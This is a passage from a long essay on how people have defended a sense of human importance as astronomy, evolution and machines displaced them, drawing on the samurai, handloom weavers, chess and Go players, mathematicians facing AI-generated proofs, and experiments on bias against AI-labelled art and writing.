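Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently of Darwin but decided that it could not account for humans. His 1870 essay *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* argued that people in the simplest societies have brains almost as good as a philosopher's, whereas natural selection should have given them brains only slightly better than an ape's. He concluded that a "superior intelligence" had guided human development. Darwin had anticipated this in 1869, when he wrote to Wallace that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child".

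More than thirty years later, Wallace (1903) accepted in *Man's Place in the Universe* that Copernicus had forced people to give up their "pride of place" but argued that newer astronomical observations had restored it.

Wallace first argued that the universe of stars is finite. Among the brighter stars, each step down in brightness roughly triples the number that astronomers can see. If this pattern had continued to the faintest stars then visible, there would have been about 1,400 million of them, but astronomers estimated at most 100 million. He inferred that telescopes were reaching the edge of the universe.

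He then tried to locate the sun within it. From Earth, the Milky Way looks like a ring that divides the sky in half, so the sun must lie in the plane of the ring. The ring also looks about equally broad on opposite sides, which suggested to Wallace that the sun is near the middle. The nearest stars are spread evenly in every direction, so the sun seemed to be at the centre of its own star cluster as well.

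Wallace argued that Earth is probably the only planet in the solar system where complex life could have developed. Such life needs a fairly steady temperature for many millions of years. He thought this required a planet at the right distance from the sun, with a dense enough atmosphere and deep oceans covering most of its surface. The planet also needs dust from deserts and volcanoes, around which rain clouds form. He suspected that planets near the edge of the universe would be too unstable. He thought the facts supported the belief that the universe exists to produce "the living soul in the perishable body of man".

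Wallace admitted that life might have arisen at the centre by a one-in-a-thousand-million chance, and that he was writing from the viewpoint of believers in a designer. He answered the objection that so vast a universe is an absurdly large means to such a small end by saying that nothing is out of proportion in infinite space and time if the end is great enough. The Spectator's *Man's Place in the Universe* (1903) treated his claims seriously and went through them in order. When Wallace expanded his article into a book, The Athenaeum wrote that it bore "the stamp of his great intellect".

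Later discoveries contradicted Wallace's astronomy. In 1918 the American astronomer Harlow Shapley placed the sun far from the centre of the Milky Way, and in the 1920s Edwin Hubble showed that other galaxies lie beyond it. Wallace and the astronomers he relied on had been misled by dust between the stars, which hides distant parts of the Milky Way in every direction. This makes an observer on Earth seem to be in the middle, just as a walker in fog seems to stand at the centre of a clear circle. Wallace was right that the sun lies close to the Milky Way's plane, and scientists still do not know how rare planets like Earth are.

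Wallace tried to restore the old basis for human importance, but people have more often chosen a new one. Kepler chose the observer's ability to move, and admirers of Copernicus chose the intellect that had worked out the truth. Cosmologists have since added the time in which humans live. Danielson quotes the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Robert Scherrer, who calculated that in a hundred billion years the expansion of the universe will have carried other galaxies out of sight. Astronomers then could not discover this expansion, so people today live in a "very special time" when they can still discover it.

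Altman's prediction that people will find some way to feel important therefore has history behind it.

### Intelligent machines as a fourth displacement

If people replaced pride in their position with pride in their intellect, as Stoffel describes, machines that outperform them intellectually threaten that newer source of pride. Two scholars added machines to Freud's list well before today's AI systems existed.

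The American historian Bruce Mazlish argued in a 1967 article, and later in his 1993 book *The Fourth Discontinuity*, that the supposed break between humans and machines was disappearing. He called it the fourth because he thought Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each already removed a supposed break in nature, an idea he borrowed from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. Copernicus made Earth one body among others in the heavens, Darwin made humans one kind of animal, and Freud connected the civilised, rational mind with its primitive and irrational parts. Mazlish argued that humans had evolved along with their tools, and that scientists were using the same concepts to explain how brains and machines work. He thought people distrusted technology largely because they were too proud to admit that they were continuous with machines.

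In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi credited the fourth revolution to Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work in the 1930s laid the foundations of computer science. In Floridi's view, Turing ended humans' unique position in logical reasoning and information processing. He argued that computers do well at many tasks that require intelligence when people do them, but without thinking or having any intelligence of their own.

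That distinction gives people another reason to see themselves as important, since they can say that only humans understand what they are doing. Psychologists have tested experimentally whether people respond to machines this way. The distinction would not help a translator whose clients are satisfied with the machine's version, because those clients are not paying for understanding.

Mazlish and Floridi, like Freud, were mainly describing how people understand themselves. But Floridi also observed that people redesign their surroundings to suit machines. A dishwasher, for example, is a box built around a very simple robot. The ideas of Copernicus and Darwin did not change people's surroundings in this way.

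### Changes in belief and changes in power

Astronomy and biology changed what people believed about themselves but left humans as powerful as before. Freud accepted that humans dominate other animals and criticised only their further belief that a gulf separates them from other animals. After Darwin disproved this belief, people went on farming, hunting and caging animals as before.

The third blow comes closest to the questions that AI raises, because it concerns who makes the decisions. But if Freud was right, unconscious impulses had always influenced people's choices, and he only pointed this out. The impulses were also people's own, and Freud hoped that patients who came to know their own minds would gain some control.

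Beliefs about the human place in nature could still affect who had power over whom. Bowler notes that in the age of imperialism, white people used ideas of progress to justify dominating peoples they considered "less advanced". This helped some groups rule others, but humans as a whole had as much influence over the Earth as before.

The arguments over Copernicus and Darwin were about two of the four senses of "central": whether the universe exists to serve humans, and whether humans are the subject of its story. People could settle these questions to their own satisfaction by telling the story differently, because they were still doing the work and making the decisions. If a bank lets an AI system decide who gets a mortgage, a family it turns down can't get the house by changing how they think about their place in the universe. People who lost their work or rank to someone else are therefore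 a closer comparison than people who lost a belief about humanity's place in the universe.

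## What became of people whose work, rank or skill was overtaken?

Japan's samurai, England's handloom weavers, chess and Go players and today's mathematicians have all faced someone or something that could replace them. Some lost their income, some lost power, and some lost only the claim to be the best. The stories they and others later told about their place often bore little relation to what had happened to them.

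### Japan's samurai after 1868

The samurai were a hereditary warrior class that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867. The country was mostly at peace in those years, so many samurai worked as officials. They made up about 5% of the population, wore swords as a mark of rank and drew hereditary stipends from the state or their lords. In 1868 a group of reformers, most of them samurai, overthrew the last shogun in the emperor's name and set out to build a modern government.

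That government soon found the samurai too expensive. Their stipends took a quarter to a third of its spending in the 1870s, according to *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023). In 1873 the government created a conscript army, which ended the samurai's monopoly on fighting. In 1876 it forbade them to carry swords and forced them to exchange their stipends for government bonds. Those with the largest stipends lost up to 75% of their annual income. The poorest were due to receive almost as much in interest as they had in stipends, but the interest was fixed and prices rose quickly over the next few years.

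Some former samurai rebelled. The largest of several revolts broke out in 1877 in Satsuma, in the far south-west, led by Saigō Takamori, who had helped to establish the government he was now fighting (Samurai Archives, *Meiji period*). The new army, made up largely of commoners' sons, defeated him within the year, and he died in the last battle.

Others became investors. The number of chartered national banks grew from 6 in 1876 to 153 three years later, and samurai and nobles supplied 76% of the capital. But only 27% of the bonds, by value, went into those banks, and Basco and Tang cite earlier research which found that commoners contributed more once private banks are included. Their statistical analysis shows that services grew faster and farming more slowly in regions with more samurai bonds and early railway stations, but it doesn't show whether the samurai who had owned the bonds prospered.

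The loss of power was also uneven. As a class, the samurai lost the right to govern, but the men who abolished their privileges were samurai too, and many others had enough schooling to become officials, teachers or police officers. A well-connected samurai in Tokyo could move from a hereditary post to an appointed one, while a low-ranking samurai in a remote province, with a small bond and no position, had few such chances.

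People worldwide know the samurai for bushido, the "way of the warrior", supposedly an ancient code of loyalty and honour. The historian Oleg Benesch has shown that most of this reputation dates from after the class had disappeared. In *Bushido* (2011), he reports that the word appears in no text before the seventeenth century and only occasionally after that, and that few Japanese knew of the concept before the 1890s. In *Inventing the Way of the Samurai* (2014), he writes that many people in the 1880s regarded the former samurai as relics.

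Benesch describes most of the people who revived the idea of bushido as fairly progressive men who knew Western languages and had spent time abroad, rather than old warriors longing for the past. Some of them admired the ideal of the English gentleman and wanted a Japanese equivalent. Nitobe Inazō, a Christian, wrote the best-known book on the subject, *Bushido: The Soul of Japan* (1900), in English. He believed he had invented the word and learned of earlier uses only shortly before he died in 1933. The Japan Times' *Inventing the Way of the Samurai* (2016), a review of Benesch's book, notes that Japanese essayists were already using it in the late 1880s and early 1890s.

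Bushido became very popular between 1898 and 1914, especially after Japan's victory over Russia in 1905. Schools and the army taught it. The same conscript army that had defeated Saigō now told farmers' sons that they had inherited the spirit of the samurai. Saigō became a hero, and in 1898 Tokyo unveiled a bronze statue of him in Ueno Park.

People had never agreed on what bushido was, so later writers could adapt it to their purposes. Benesch writes that it "can be mobilized for almost any contingency" (quoted in Frog in Well's *Reading Note*, 2015). Militarists used it in the 1930s, it fell out of favour after Japan's defeat in 1945, and it has been popular again since the 1980s.

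The samurai became more central to Japan's story after they lost their function. This gives only limited support to Altman's prediction, which was about how people feel about their own lives. A samurai who lost his stipend at thirty was over fifty when the bushido boom began, and for much of the time between, others had thought his class obsolete. The story then flattered the whole nation, including the commoners who had replaced him, but it didn't bring back his stipend or his office.

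### England's handloom weavers

Handloom weavers lost their income before they lost their work. Most wove cotton at home with yarn from a manufacturer, who paid them for each finished piece. In 1768 a weaver in Manchester earned about 70% of what a building labourer did, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017). In the following decades new machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, but there was still no machine to weave it. Manufacturers competed for weavers, who between 1793 and 1817 earned on average 93% more than they would have at the 1768 ratio, or about a third more than a building labourer. Historians call this period the golden age of the handloom weaver.

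Allen, an economic historian, argues that the golden age of handloom weaving led to its own end. The clergyman Edmund Cartwright had patented a mechanical loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 trying to perfect it, but it never made a profit. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1802. It sent the shuttle across the cloth 35 times a minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged about 65 over the working day.

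The slower power loom could compete for several reasons. Factory owners could run it for twelve to fourteen hours a day, while weavers at home worked about nine and a half and usually took Monday off. The women who operated it earned less than handloom weavers. Another new machine stiffened the yarn with flour paste before it went on the loom, so one worker with an assistant could run two looms. Above all, handloom weavers were expensive at the time, so replacing them saved a lot of money. Allen calculates that if weavers had still earned 70% of a labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed a speed of about 70 to make money, which engineers did not reach until around 1820.

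This calculation depends on a model of what each method cost, and another economic historian, G. N. von Tunzelmann, concluded that hand weaving could still compete in the mid-1830s. Allen finds support for his view in Ireland. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but in the 1840s Ulster's weavers still wove it by hand because their labour was cheap. Manufacturers installed power looms there in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had raised wages.

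In Britain, power looms took over within about thirty years, as Allen's figures show:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none |
| 1806 | 184,000 | about 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 100% |

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s, but job counts alone would not have shown the trouble for a long time. There were almost as many weavers in 1832 as in 1820, although power looms by then wove more than half the cloth. Cheap factory cloth had lowered the price of a piece, and weavers stayed in the trade and accepted less for each one. By the middle of the century, a building labourer earned three to four times as much as the remaining weavers.

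Weavers had never had much political power, and they could not gain it when they needed it. In 1808 they asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and the House of Commons refused. In 1826 crowds in Lancashire smashed more than a thousand power looms in a few days, and soldiers shot several people dead. In the late 1830s the government sent officials to investigate the weavers' distress. One concluded that the only thing left to do was warn weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

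The weavers also had a strong sense of who they were. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson described communities proud of their skill and independence, with self-taught poets, musicians and botanists among them. A weaver at home could stop to work in the garden and make up the time in the evening. The Lancashire weaver John Grimshaw wrote a song warning others that in a factory they would have to get up when the bell rang and could no longer walk in their gardens during the day.

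None of this affected what a merchant would pay for calico, because his customers couldn't tell from a shirt whether the weaver had owned a garden. Some weavers might have still felt central to their villages, but they would have been hungry. Their children could at least go to work in the mills or on the railways, whereas horses had no other work to move to when engines replaced them.

### Chess and Go players

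When Cartwright argued in 1784 that a machine could weave, he mentioned a mechanical chess player then on show in London. It was a fraud, with a man hiding inside. A machine first beat the world champion in a match in May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov over six games. *Newsweek* had announced the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand".

Chess has thrived since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Chess.com, its largest website, announced 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts are probably inactive, but far more people now play and watch chess online than could have in 1997. Few people watch the round-the-clock tournaments between chess programs.

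The effect on the best players' earnings is harder to judge. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for a prize fund of about $3 million in 1990, seven years before Deep Blue's victory. The 2024 world championship match had a fund of $2.5 million, much less after inflation. But rival organisations fought over the title for years in between, so the drop isn't good evidence that computers reduced earnings. Some players also now earn money by streaming their games or teaching online.

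Chess players did lose their authority. Before strong programs existed, the world's best players were the final judges of whether a move was good, and amateurs had to trust their judgment. Today an amateur can watch a game with an on-screen bar that shows a program's evaluation of the position, and may know that the world champion has blundered before the champion does. Even grandmaster commentators check their opinions against the program. Players are still central in the sense that they do the work, but they are no longer the final judges of how well they do it.

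Chess players still do the work because the rules require it. A player who consults a program during a tournament game is cheating, and organisers search players and their phones to prevent it. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move, the main international federation allows them to use programs. Most top-level correspondence games now end in draws, and the public takes little interest. People wanted to watch humans compete, and they could still do so where federations kept machines out.

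In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Many experts had expected this to take another decade. At the time, Lee said, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

Lee retired in November 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world again, there would still be something that nobody could defeat. In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his world, because he had learned Go as a kind of art and no longer enjoyed it. He had also been in a long dispute with South Korea's Go association, which may have made it easier to leave. But he had fame, money and an audience, and he still could not convince himself that it was worth continuing to play. Altman's prediction is about people in general, so one man's experience doesn't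 refute it, but Lee's case does show that someone can keep the outward signs of being the main character and stop feeling like one.

Other professionals stayed and got better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each move, KataGo, a program stronger than any human, chose its own best move in the same position and estimated both moves' chances of leading to a win. If KataGo's move had a 55% chance and the human's had 52%, the human's move gave up three percentage points and scored 97 out of 100.

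The quality of human Go play had barely changed in 66 years, but it began to rise sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The first move that creates a sequence not found in the records of earlier games should come later as those records grow. For decades it did, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier.

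Novel moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, a move that departed from all earlier games scored on average 0.61 points less than a familiar one, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the gap was about 0.09 points, because familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11. These amounts are small for a single move, but each player makes about thirty moves in the part of the game the study covers.

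Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised what the programs do. When they left out every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, where players could hardly have memorised an answer because 99% of games have reached a position new to the records by move 21. Moves that players made just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line improved as well. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, as if players had seen them before 2016.

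These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't prove that the programs caused the improvement. There was no comparison group of professionals who had never heard of AlphaGo, and the researchers leave open whether novelty improved play or something else caused both. KataGo may also give higher scores to a style that players learned from similar programs. Even so, a sudden change after 66 years of little change is hard to explain without the programs. Scientific American noted that the improvement may not be enough for humans to beat the best programs consistently.

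The Go players' experience differs from that of the Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI after their clinics had adopted it. Go players study with programs but have to compete without them, so tournaments regularly test what they can do alone, and they lose if they have learned nothing. Few workplaces have such a test, because an employer who has paid for a program has little reason to take it away to check how well the staff work without it.

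### Why games are a favourable case

If Lee plays a weaker move than AlphaGo would have, he may lose the game, but nobody's health or safety is at risk. Organisers can therefore ban stronger AI players without harming anyone. But a hospital that banned a more accurate diagnostic system so that its doctors could still feel important would harm its patients.

Chess spectators also come to see a person play, whereas the merchant who bought calico did not care whether a person had woven it. Most work is more like weaving than chess in this respect, although teaching, care and the arts resemble both. A pupil may want both to learn algebra and to please a particular teacher.

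Most people who play chess well have never made a living from it. If chess is to be a model for a world in which AI does most of the work, millions of people will need to enjoy what they do without being paid for it, as amateur players already do, and get their income from somewhere else.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is somewhere between a game and a trade. Mathematicians often choose problems because they are beautiful or famously hard, and they admire one another's solutions much as chess players do. But physicists, engineers and cryptographers use mathematicians' results, and need them to be correct whether or not a person found them.

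On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released to the public, The Next Web reported. In September, the company had made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, based on work by the same model. The manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a proof, for one class of objects, of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

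Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the text. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or interesting. Referees at mathematical journals often spend months on one long paper, so experts may need years to review all 722 manuscripts in the usual way.

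Some mathematicians had already tried to say what work would be left for them. In January 2026 Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, probably the best-known living mathematician, wrote that AI had solved a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős more or less by itself, after some feedback on an earlier attempt. He was more interested in how quickly AI tools could write and rewrite an explanation of the proof. He thought that Erdős's problems varied greatly in difficulty and that many of those AI had solved had received little attention.

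The following month Mohammed Abouzaid, Andrew Blumberg, Martin Hairer and colleagues published *First Proof*, ten questions from their unpublished research. They had found the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time, so people could test AI systems on problems whose solutions were not on the internet. They pointed out that this tests only the last and most clearly defined stage of research. Before anyone can prove a statement, someone has to decide which question is worth asking and develop the ideas needed to ask it.

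On this view, a mathematician's role is to choose the questions, much as OpenAI's researchers still set priorities for the company's "automated research intern". The job is important, but it would need fewer people if each of them could hand a hundred questions to a machine. Students may also find it harder to prepare for, because they usually learn which questions are good by working for years on modest ones, which are the first that a machine takes over. Both *First Proof* and Tao's remarks came out months before OpenAI's release, so they don't show how mathematicians would react to a machine that produced hundreds of results at once.

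An older answer may last longer because it does not depend on what machines are unable to do. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the American mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians' job is to help people understand mathematics, rather than to produce theorems. He recalled the argument over the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Two mathematicians had proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer that checked far more cases than a person could. Thurston thought that people had objected mostly because they were disappointed that the proof did not help them see why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it.

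If Thurston was right, 722 manuscripts would give mathematicians more to do, because somebody has to understand them. Weavers also had more work when machines made yarn cheap and weaving skill scarce, but the high demand for weavers made it profitable to replace them. Mathematicians who can check and explain a machine's proof may soon be in short supply too, and this gives AI companies a reason to automate that work. Lean already does part of the checking, and Tao was impressed by how well AI could rewrite an explanation.

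A machine can't understand a proof on a person's behalf, however good its explanations become. Someone who wants to understand why a theorem is true has to do the thinking, just as someone who wants to be fit has to do the exercise. It is less clear whether anyone will pay for this. An engineer who needs an equation solved needs only the solution. Universities pay mathematicians partly to teach, and governments fund research partly because it has been useful. If machines supplied the useful results, mathematicians would need to persuade taxpayers that human understanding is worth funding for its own sake, as opera companies and museums already must for their work.

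Mathematicians have so far kept their income and most of their influence over the subject, but they are starting to describe themselves as people who choose questions or understand answers, rather than people who prove theorems. Because most of them have not yet lost anything, this may be an honest discovery about what mattered all along. It may also be a response to a loss they see coming, and an outsider would have trouble telling which.

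### The groups that people remember

All of these groups are well known, which makes them a poor sample. The samurai were a literate ruling class, and a modern state later used their legend. Newspapers interview chess champions. The weavers left petitions and songs, but Thompson still felt he had to rescue them from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Few people looking for examples will think of groups that lost their work and were then forgotten. Altman claims that all of human history shows people finding a way to stay at the centre, but the historical record mostly leaves out those who did not.

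Before there were spinning machines, women all over England spun yarn by hand at home. Allen estimates that by 1770 the wool industry employed most of the women in England. He believes that spinners' wages had risen over the previous century and that this encouraged inventors to build the first spinning machines, though Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have argued that most spinners earned very little. When factories began to sell cheap yarn, the women stopped spinning, and their families had to live on what the men earned. A farm labourer's wage was often too low to support a family, so many who had eaten white bread and beef now ate potatoes and porridge.

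The spinners lost their work earlier than the weavers, and there were more of them, but people at the time mostly discussed the results as a problem of poor farm labourers and the cost of supporting them. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett visited Withington, a Gloucestershire village that had once spun yarn for the blanket makers of Witney. He saw that the village's decay was partly due to machines, and noted that the women and girls there now counted as surplus population.

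## Do people defend a special place for humans as machines improve?

Some mathematicians may be redefining their job to keep a role that machines have not taken yet. Alan Turing suspected a similar motive in people who denied that machines could ever think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections, including one he called "heads in the sand", which held that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that they cannot exist.

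Turing observed that people like to think humans are superior to the rest of creation. They would most like this superiority to be necessary, because then humans could not lose their commanding position. He expected intellectuals to feel this most strongly, since they value thinking highly and tend to base human superiority on it. He saw no argument there to refute. He wrote that consolation would be more suitable and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

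Turing was kinder to critics who listed things no machine would ever do, such as fall in love, have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought most of them were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job. If so, they should change their minds when they see better machines, whereas people who need humans to be superior would look for a new reason to deny that those machines think.

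### The AI effect

As machines improved, many people found new reasons to think humans were special. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of artificial intelligence, Pamela McCorduck noted that each time somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good draughts, critics replied that this was not thinking. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler had already defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Researchers now use the term "AI effect" for this habit of discounting what machines can do.

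Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, publicly changed his mind about whether chess requires thought. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996, an early version of Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of positions. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

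Turing's own test has had a similar fate. According to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of conversations when researchers told it to play a humanlike character. Few people concluded that GPT-4.5 could think. The paper points out that the standard for passing can change, because a machine's success depends on what judges expect of people and machines, and judges can learn to expect something else. It quotes the writer Brian Christian, who was once one of the humans in such a contest. He looked forward to the year after humans first lost, when people would have to learn to be better friends, artists and parents, and would return "more human than ever".

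*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) compares some of these retreats to a "god of the gaps", the theologians' phrase for a faith that finds God only in what science has not explained, and so has less room after every discovery. A list of essential human qualities that machines lack could shrink in the same way. The essay also describes a double standard. People know that humans are unreliable, recite things from memory and sometimes get an answer by luck, but they may take the same traits in an AI system as proof that it is only a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by probability.

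### Which traits people call essential

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford University, became interested in this question when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players and they noticed that people discussing the news soon turned to what AI still could not do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). They listed twenty human traits. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, including having a sense of humour, feeling love, being moral and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division: respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty traits, but by much more on the distinctive ones.

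In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the "artificial intelligence revolution" or the remarkable features of trees, then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential. A later experiment that merely mentioned that AI was improving had the same result. The five studies, published in 2023, had 5,111 participants in total.

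Santoro and Monin also expected people to give less weight to the traits that AI shares, but those who had read about AI considered logic just as essential to being human as other participants did. They named their finding the "AI effect", but it differs from the one McCorduck and Tesler described. Critics of the draughts program stopped counting an ability as intelligence, whereas these participants gave more weight to other traits without discounting the shared ones.

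The experiment took place in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and Santoro and Monin have since asked whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened. Some of the ten distinctive traits on their list may also no longer seem distinctively human to participants, because chatbots now make jokes and have recognisable personalities, or at least imitate both. Repeating the experiment with the old list would show whether people still value those traits more after reading about AI or now favour others.

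In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found in a preliminary study that the Go champion's defeat threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined. They expected people to compensate by valuing other human attributes. Social psychologists call this social creativity. A group that does badly in one comparison picks another in which it does well. In the classic example, a French study of children competing to build the best hut, one group had been given poorer materials, so it planted a garden around its hut and argued that the garden should count.

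Machines can also lower people's opinion of one another. *AI-induced dehumanization* studied how people see human employees after dealing with AI that seems socially and emotionally capable. Participants saw such systems as having a somewhat humanlike mind, though less of one than a person has. They then saw people as closer to that lower level and treated employees worse. When the AI had abilities that no human could have, the effect reversed, and participants saw people as more human by contrast.

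This may limit how far Santoro and Monin's finding applies. Their participants read about AI before most people had talked with it, when it was easy to think of as alien. *Artefacts of Change*, a philosophical paper about humanoid robots, anticipates both reactions. It says people may keep looking for traits that set them apart or come to see themselves as more like machines.

### Art and writing with an AI label

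Other researchers show people the same picture or poem, labelled as the work of either a human or AI, so any difference in the ratings must come from what people believe about its maker. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues ran four such experiments with 1,708 people in all. When participants thought AI had made an artwork, they liked it less, found it less creative and felt less awe. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. The researchers concluded that people were defending creativity as one of the last things that seemed to make humans unique.

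*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes two experiments, with 50 and 372 listeners, in which people appreciated music less when they thought AI had composed it, especially if they considered creativity uniquely human. Activity also fell in the part of their nervous system that calms the body, which the researchers took as a sign of threat. The review warns that these findings may not hold for other music or settings.

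The largest set of experiments concerns writing. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans spent about two years trying to stop readers from giving lower ratings to writing labeled as AI-generated, in sixteen experiments with 27,491 people. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports that the researchers switched between poems and stories and replaced human characters with aliens and robots. They also asked some readers to judge only coherence and logic, had others read about how capable machines are, and gave the program a name and a gender. Readers still gave lower ratings to whatever they thought a machine had written, and lowered them just as much when they believed a person had used AI as a tool.

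Results for visual art are less uniform. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the existing experiments and found that an AI label moderately reduced how much meaning, skill and creativity people saw in a picture. The label slightly reduced how much they liked the picture and even how favourably they judged its colours and shapes. The bias was weaker in younger audiences and stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. In Dolan's *Bias against AI art is so deep* (2026), De Rooij told PsyPost that the bias might be temporary, like nineteenth-century worries about photography. He also thought that many experiments exaggerate it by presenting AI as an artist working alone, which is rarely how artists use it.

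A broader meta-analysis, reported under the title *Descriptive Statistics*, also covers reactions to AI in finance, medicine, law and entertainment. It combines 440 effects from 172 studies published up to 2023, with about 76,000 participants. It measures effects using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. A negative value means people responded worse to AI than to a human.

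| Studies included | Average effect of an AI label (d) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.21 |
| From 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 |
| From 2020 onwards | −0.12 |
| AI compared with a human expert | −0.27 |
| AI compared with a human who is not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI described as worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI described as equally good | −0.23 |
| AI described as better | −0.11 |

The average penalty for AI is small. If one person rated a service from a human and another rated the same service from AI, the first would give the higher rating about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. Results vary so widely across studies that, by the meta-analysis's estimate, a new study could plausibly find anything from a severe penalty for AI (−1.20) to a clear preference for it (0.78). Unlike de Rooij, the meta-analysis found no link between the penalty and participants' average age, so it is uncertain whether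 the bias will fade as older generations die.

Small differences in ratings may hide stronger preferences. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) asked 250 people to rate artworks and another 102 to choose between two works. The results differed, and the preference for human art appeared when people had to choose. Buyers usually choose between things, so ratings may understate how much they favor human art in a shop or gallery.

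Seeing AI's work can even make people think better of human creativity, including their own. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* describes experiments in which participants saw two paintings and thought better of the human one when the other was labeled as AI. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, found that people became more confident in their own creative ability after seeing work they believed was by AI than work they believed was by another person. Lee Sedol had the opposite experience, but a Go player who loses to a program cannot deny that it plays well.

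### Wounded pride or a lesson learned

Millet and his colleagues explain such results by arguing that people value belonging to the only creative or highly intelligent species. When a capable machine threatens this status, people protect their self-respect by changing the standard so that humans still come first. Hofstadter's remark about chess suggests that people may also change the standard because a machine has shown them that a task they treated as a sign of understanding can be done without it. They can learn this whether or not they feel threatened.

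The two explanations are hard to separate with the evidence from art. People who believe that only humans can be creative have more to lose when a machine paints well. But their belief alone would lead them to call its painting less creative, even if they didn't feel threatened.

People can also prefer human work without taking pride in being human. In 1937 a Rotterdam museum acquired a newly discovered Vermeer, which critics praised as a masterpiece. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed in 1945 that he had painted it, and it lost nearly all its value although the painting itself had not changed. Since van Meegeren was human, the museum's visitors cared about where the painting came from rather than about defending their species. This fits research by Raj, Berg and Seamans, who found that of the factors they measured, readers' sense of authenticity best explained the lower ratings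 of AI writing.

The broad meta-analysis gives more direct evidence against pride. If people were defending humanity, they should prefer any human to a machine, yet they showed no such preference when the human was not an expert. They also minded AI much less when they read that it performed better than the human. Both findings suggest that people were judging who would do the job well. In the most recent studies, people on average thought no worse of AI than of a human, though they still felt less warmly about it and were less willing to use it. If pride matters, it probably affects feelings more than judgements of ability.

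Neither explanation fits Santoro and Monin's results well. If people protect their pride by changing the standard, they should have rated logic lower, as the psychologists predicted. They should also have rated it lower if they had learned from machines that logic needs no special human quality. Perhaps reading about AI makes people think about what AI lacks, while reading about trees does not.

If people were asked in advance which test would convince them that a machine understands, and were then told that a machine had passed it, many would probably reject the test. Their rejection might not settle the matter, because a person who was already confident that machines understand nothing could reasonably decide that the test was bad, just as a teacher would doubt an exam that a parrot had passed.

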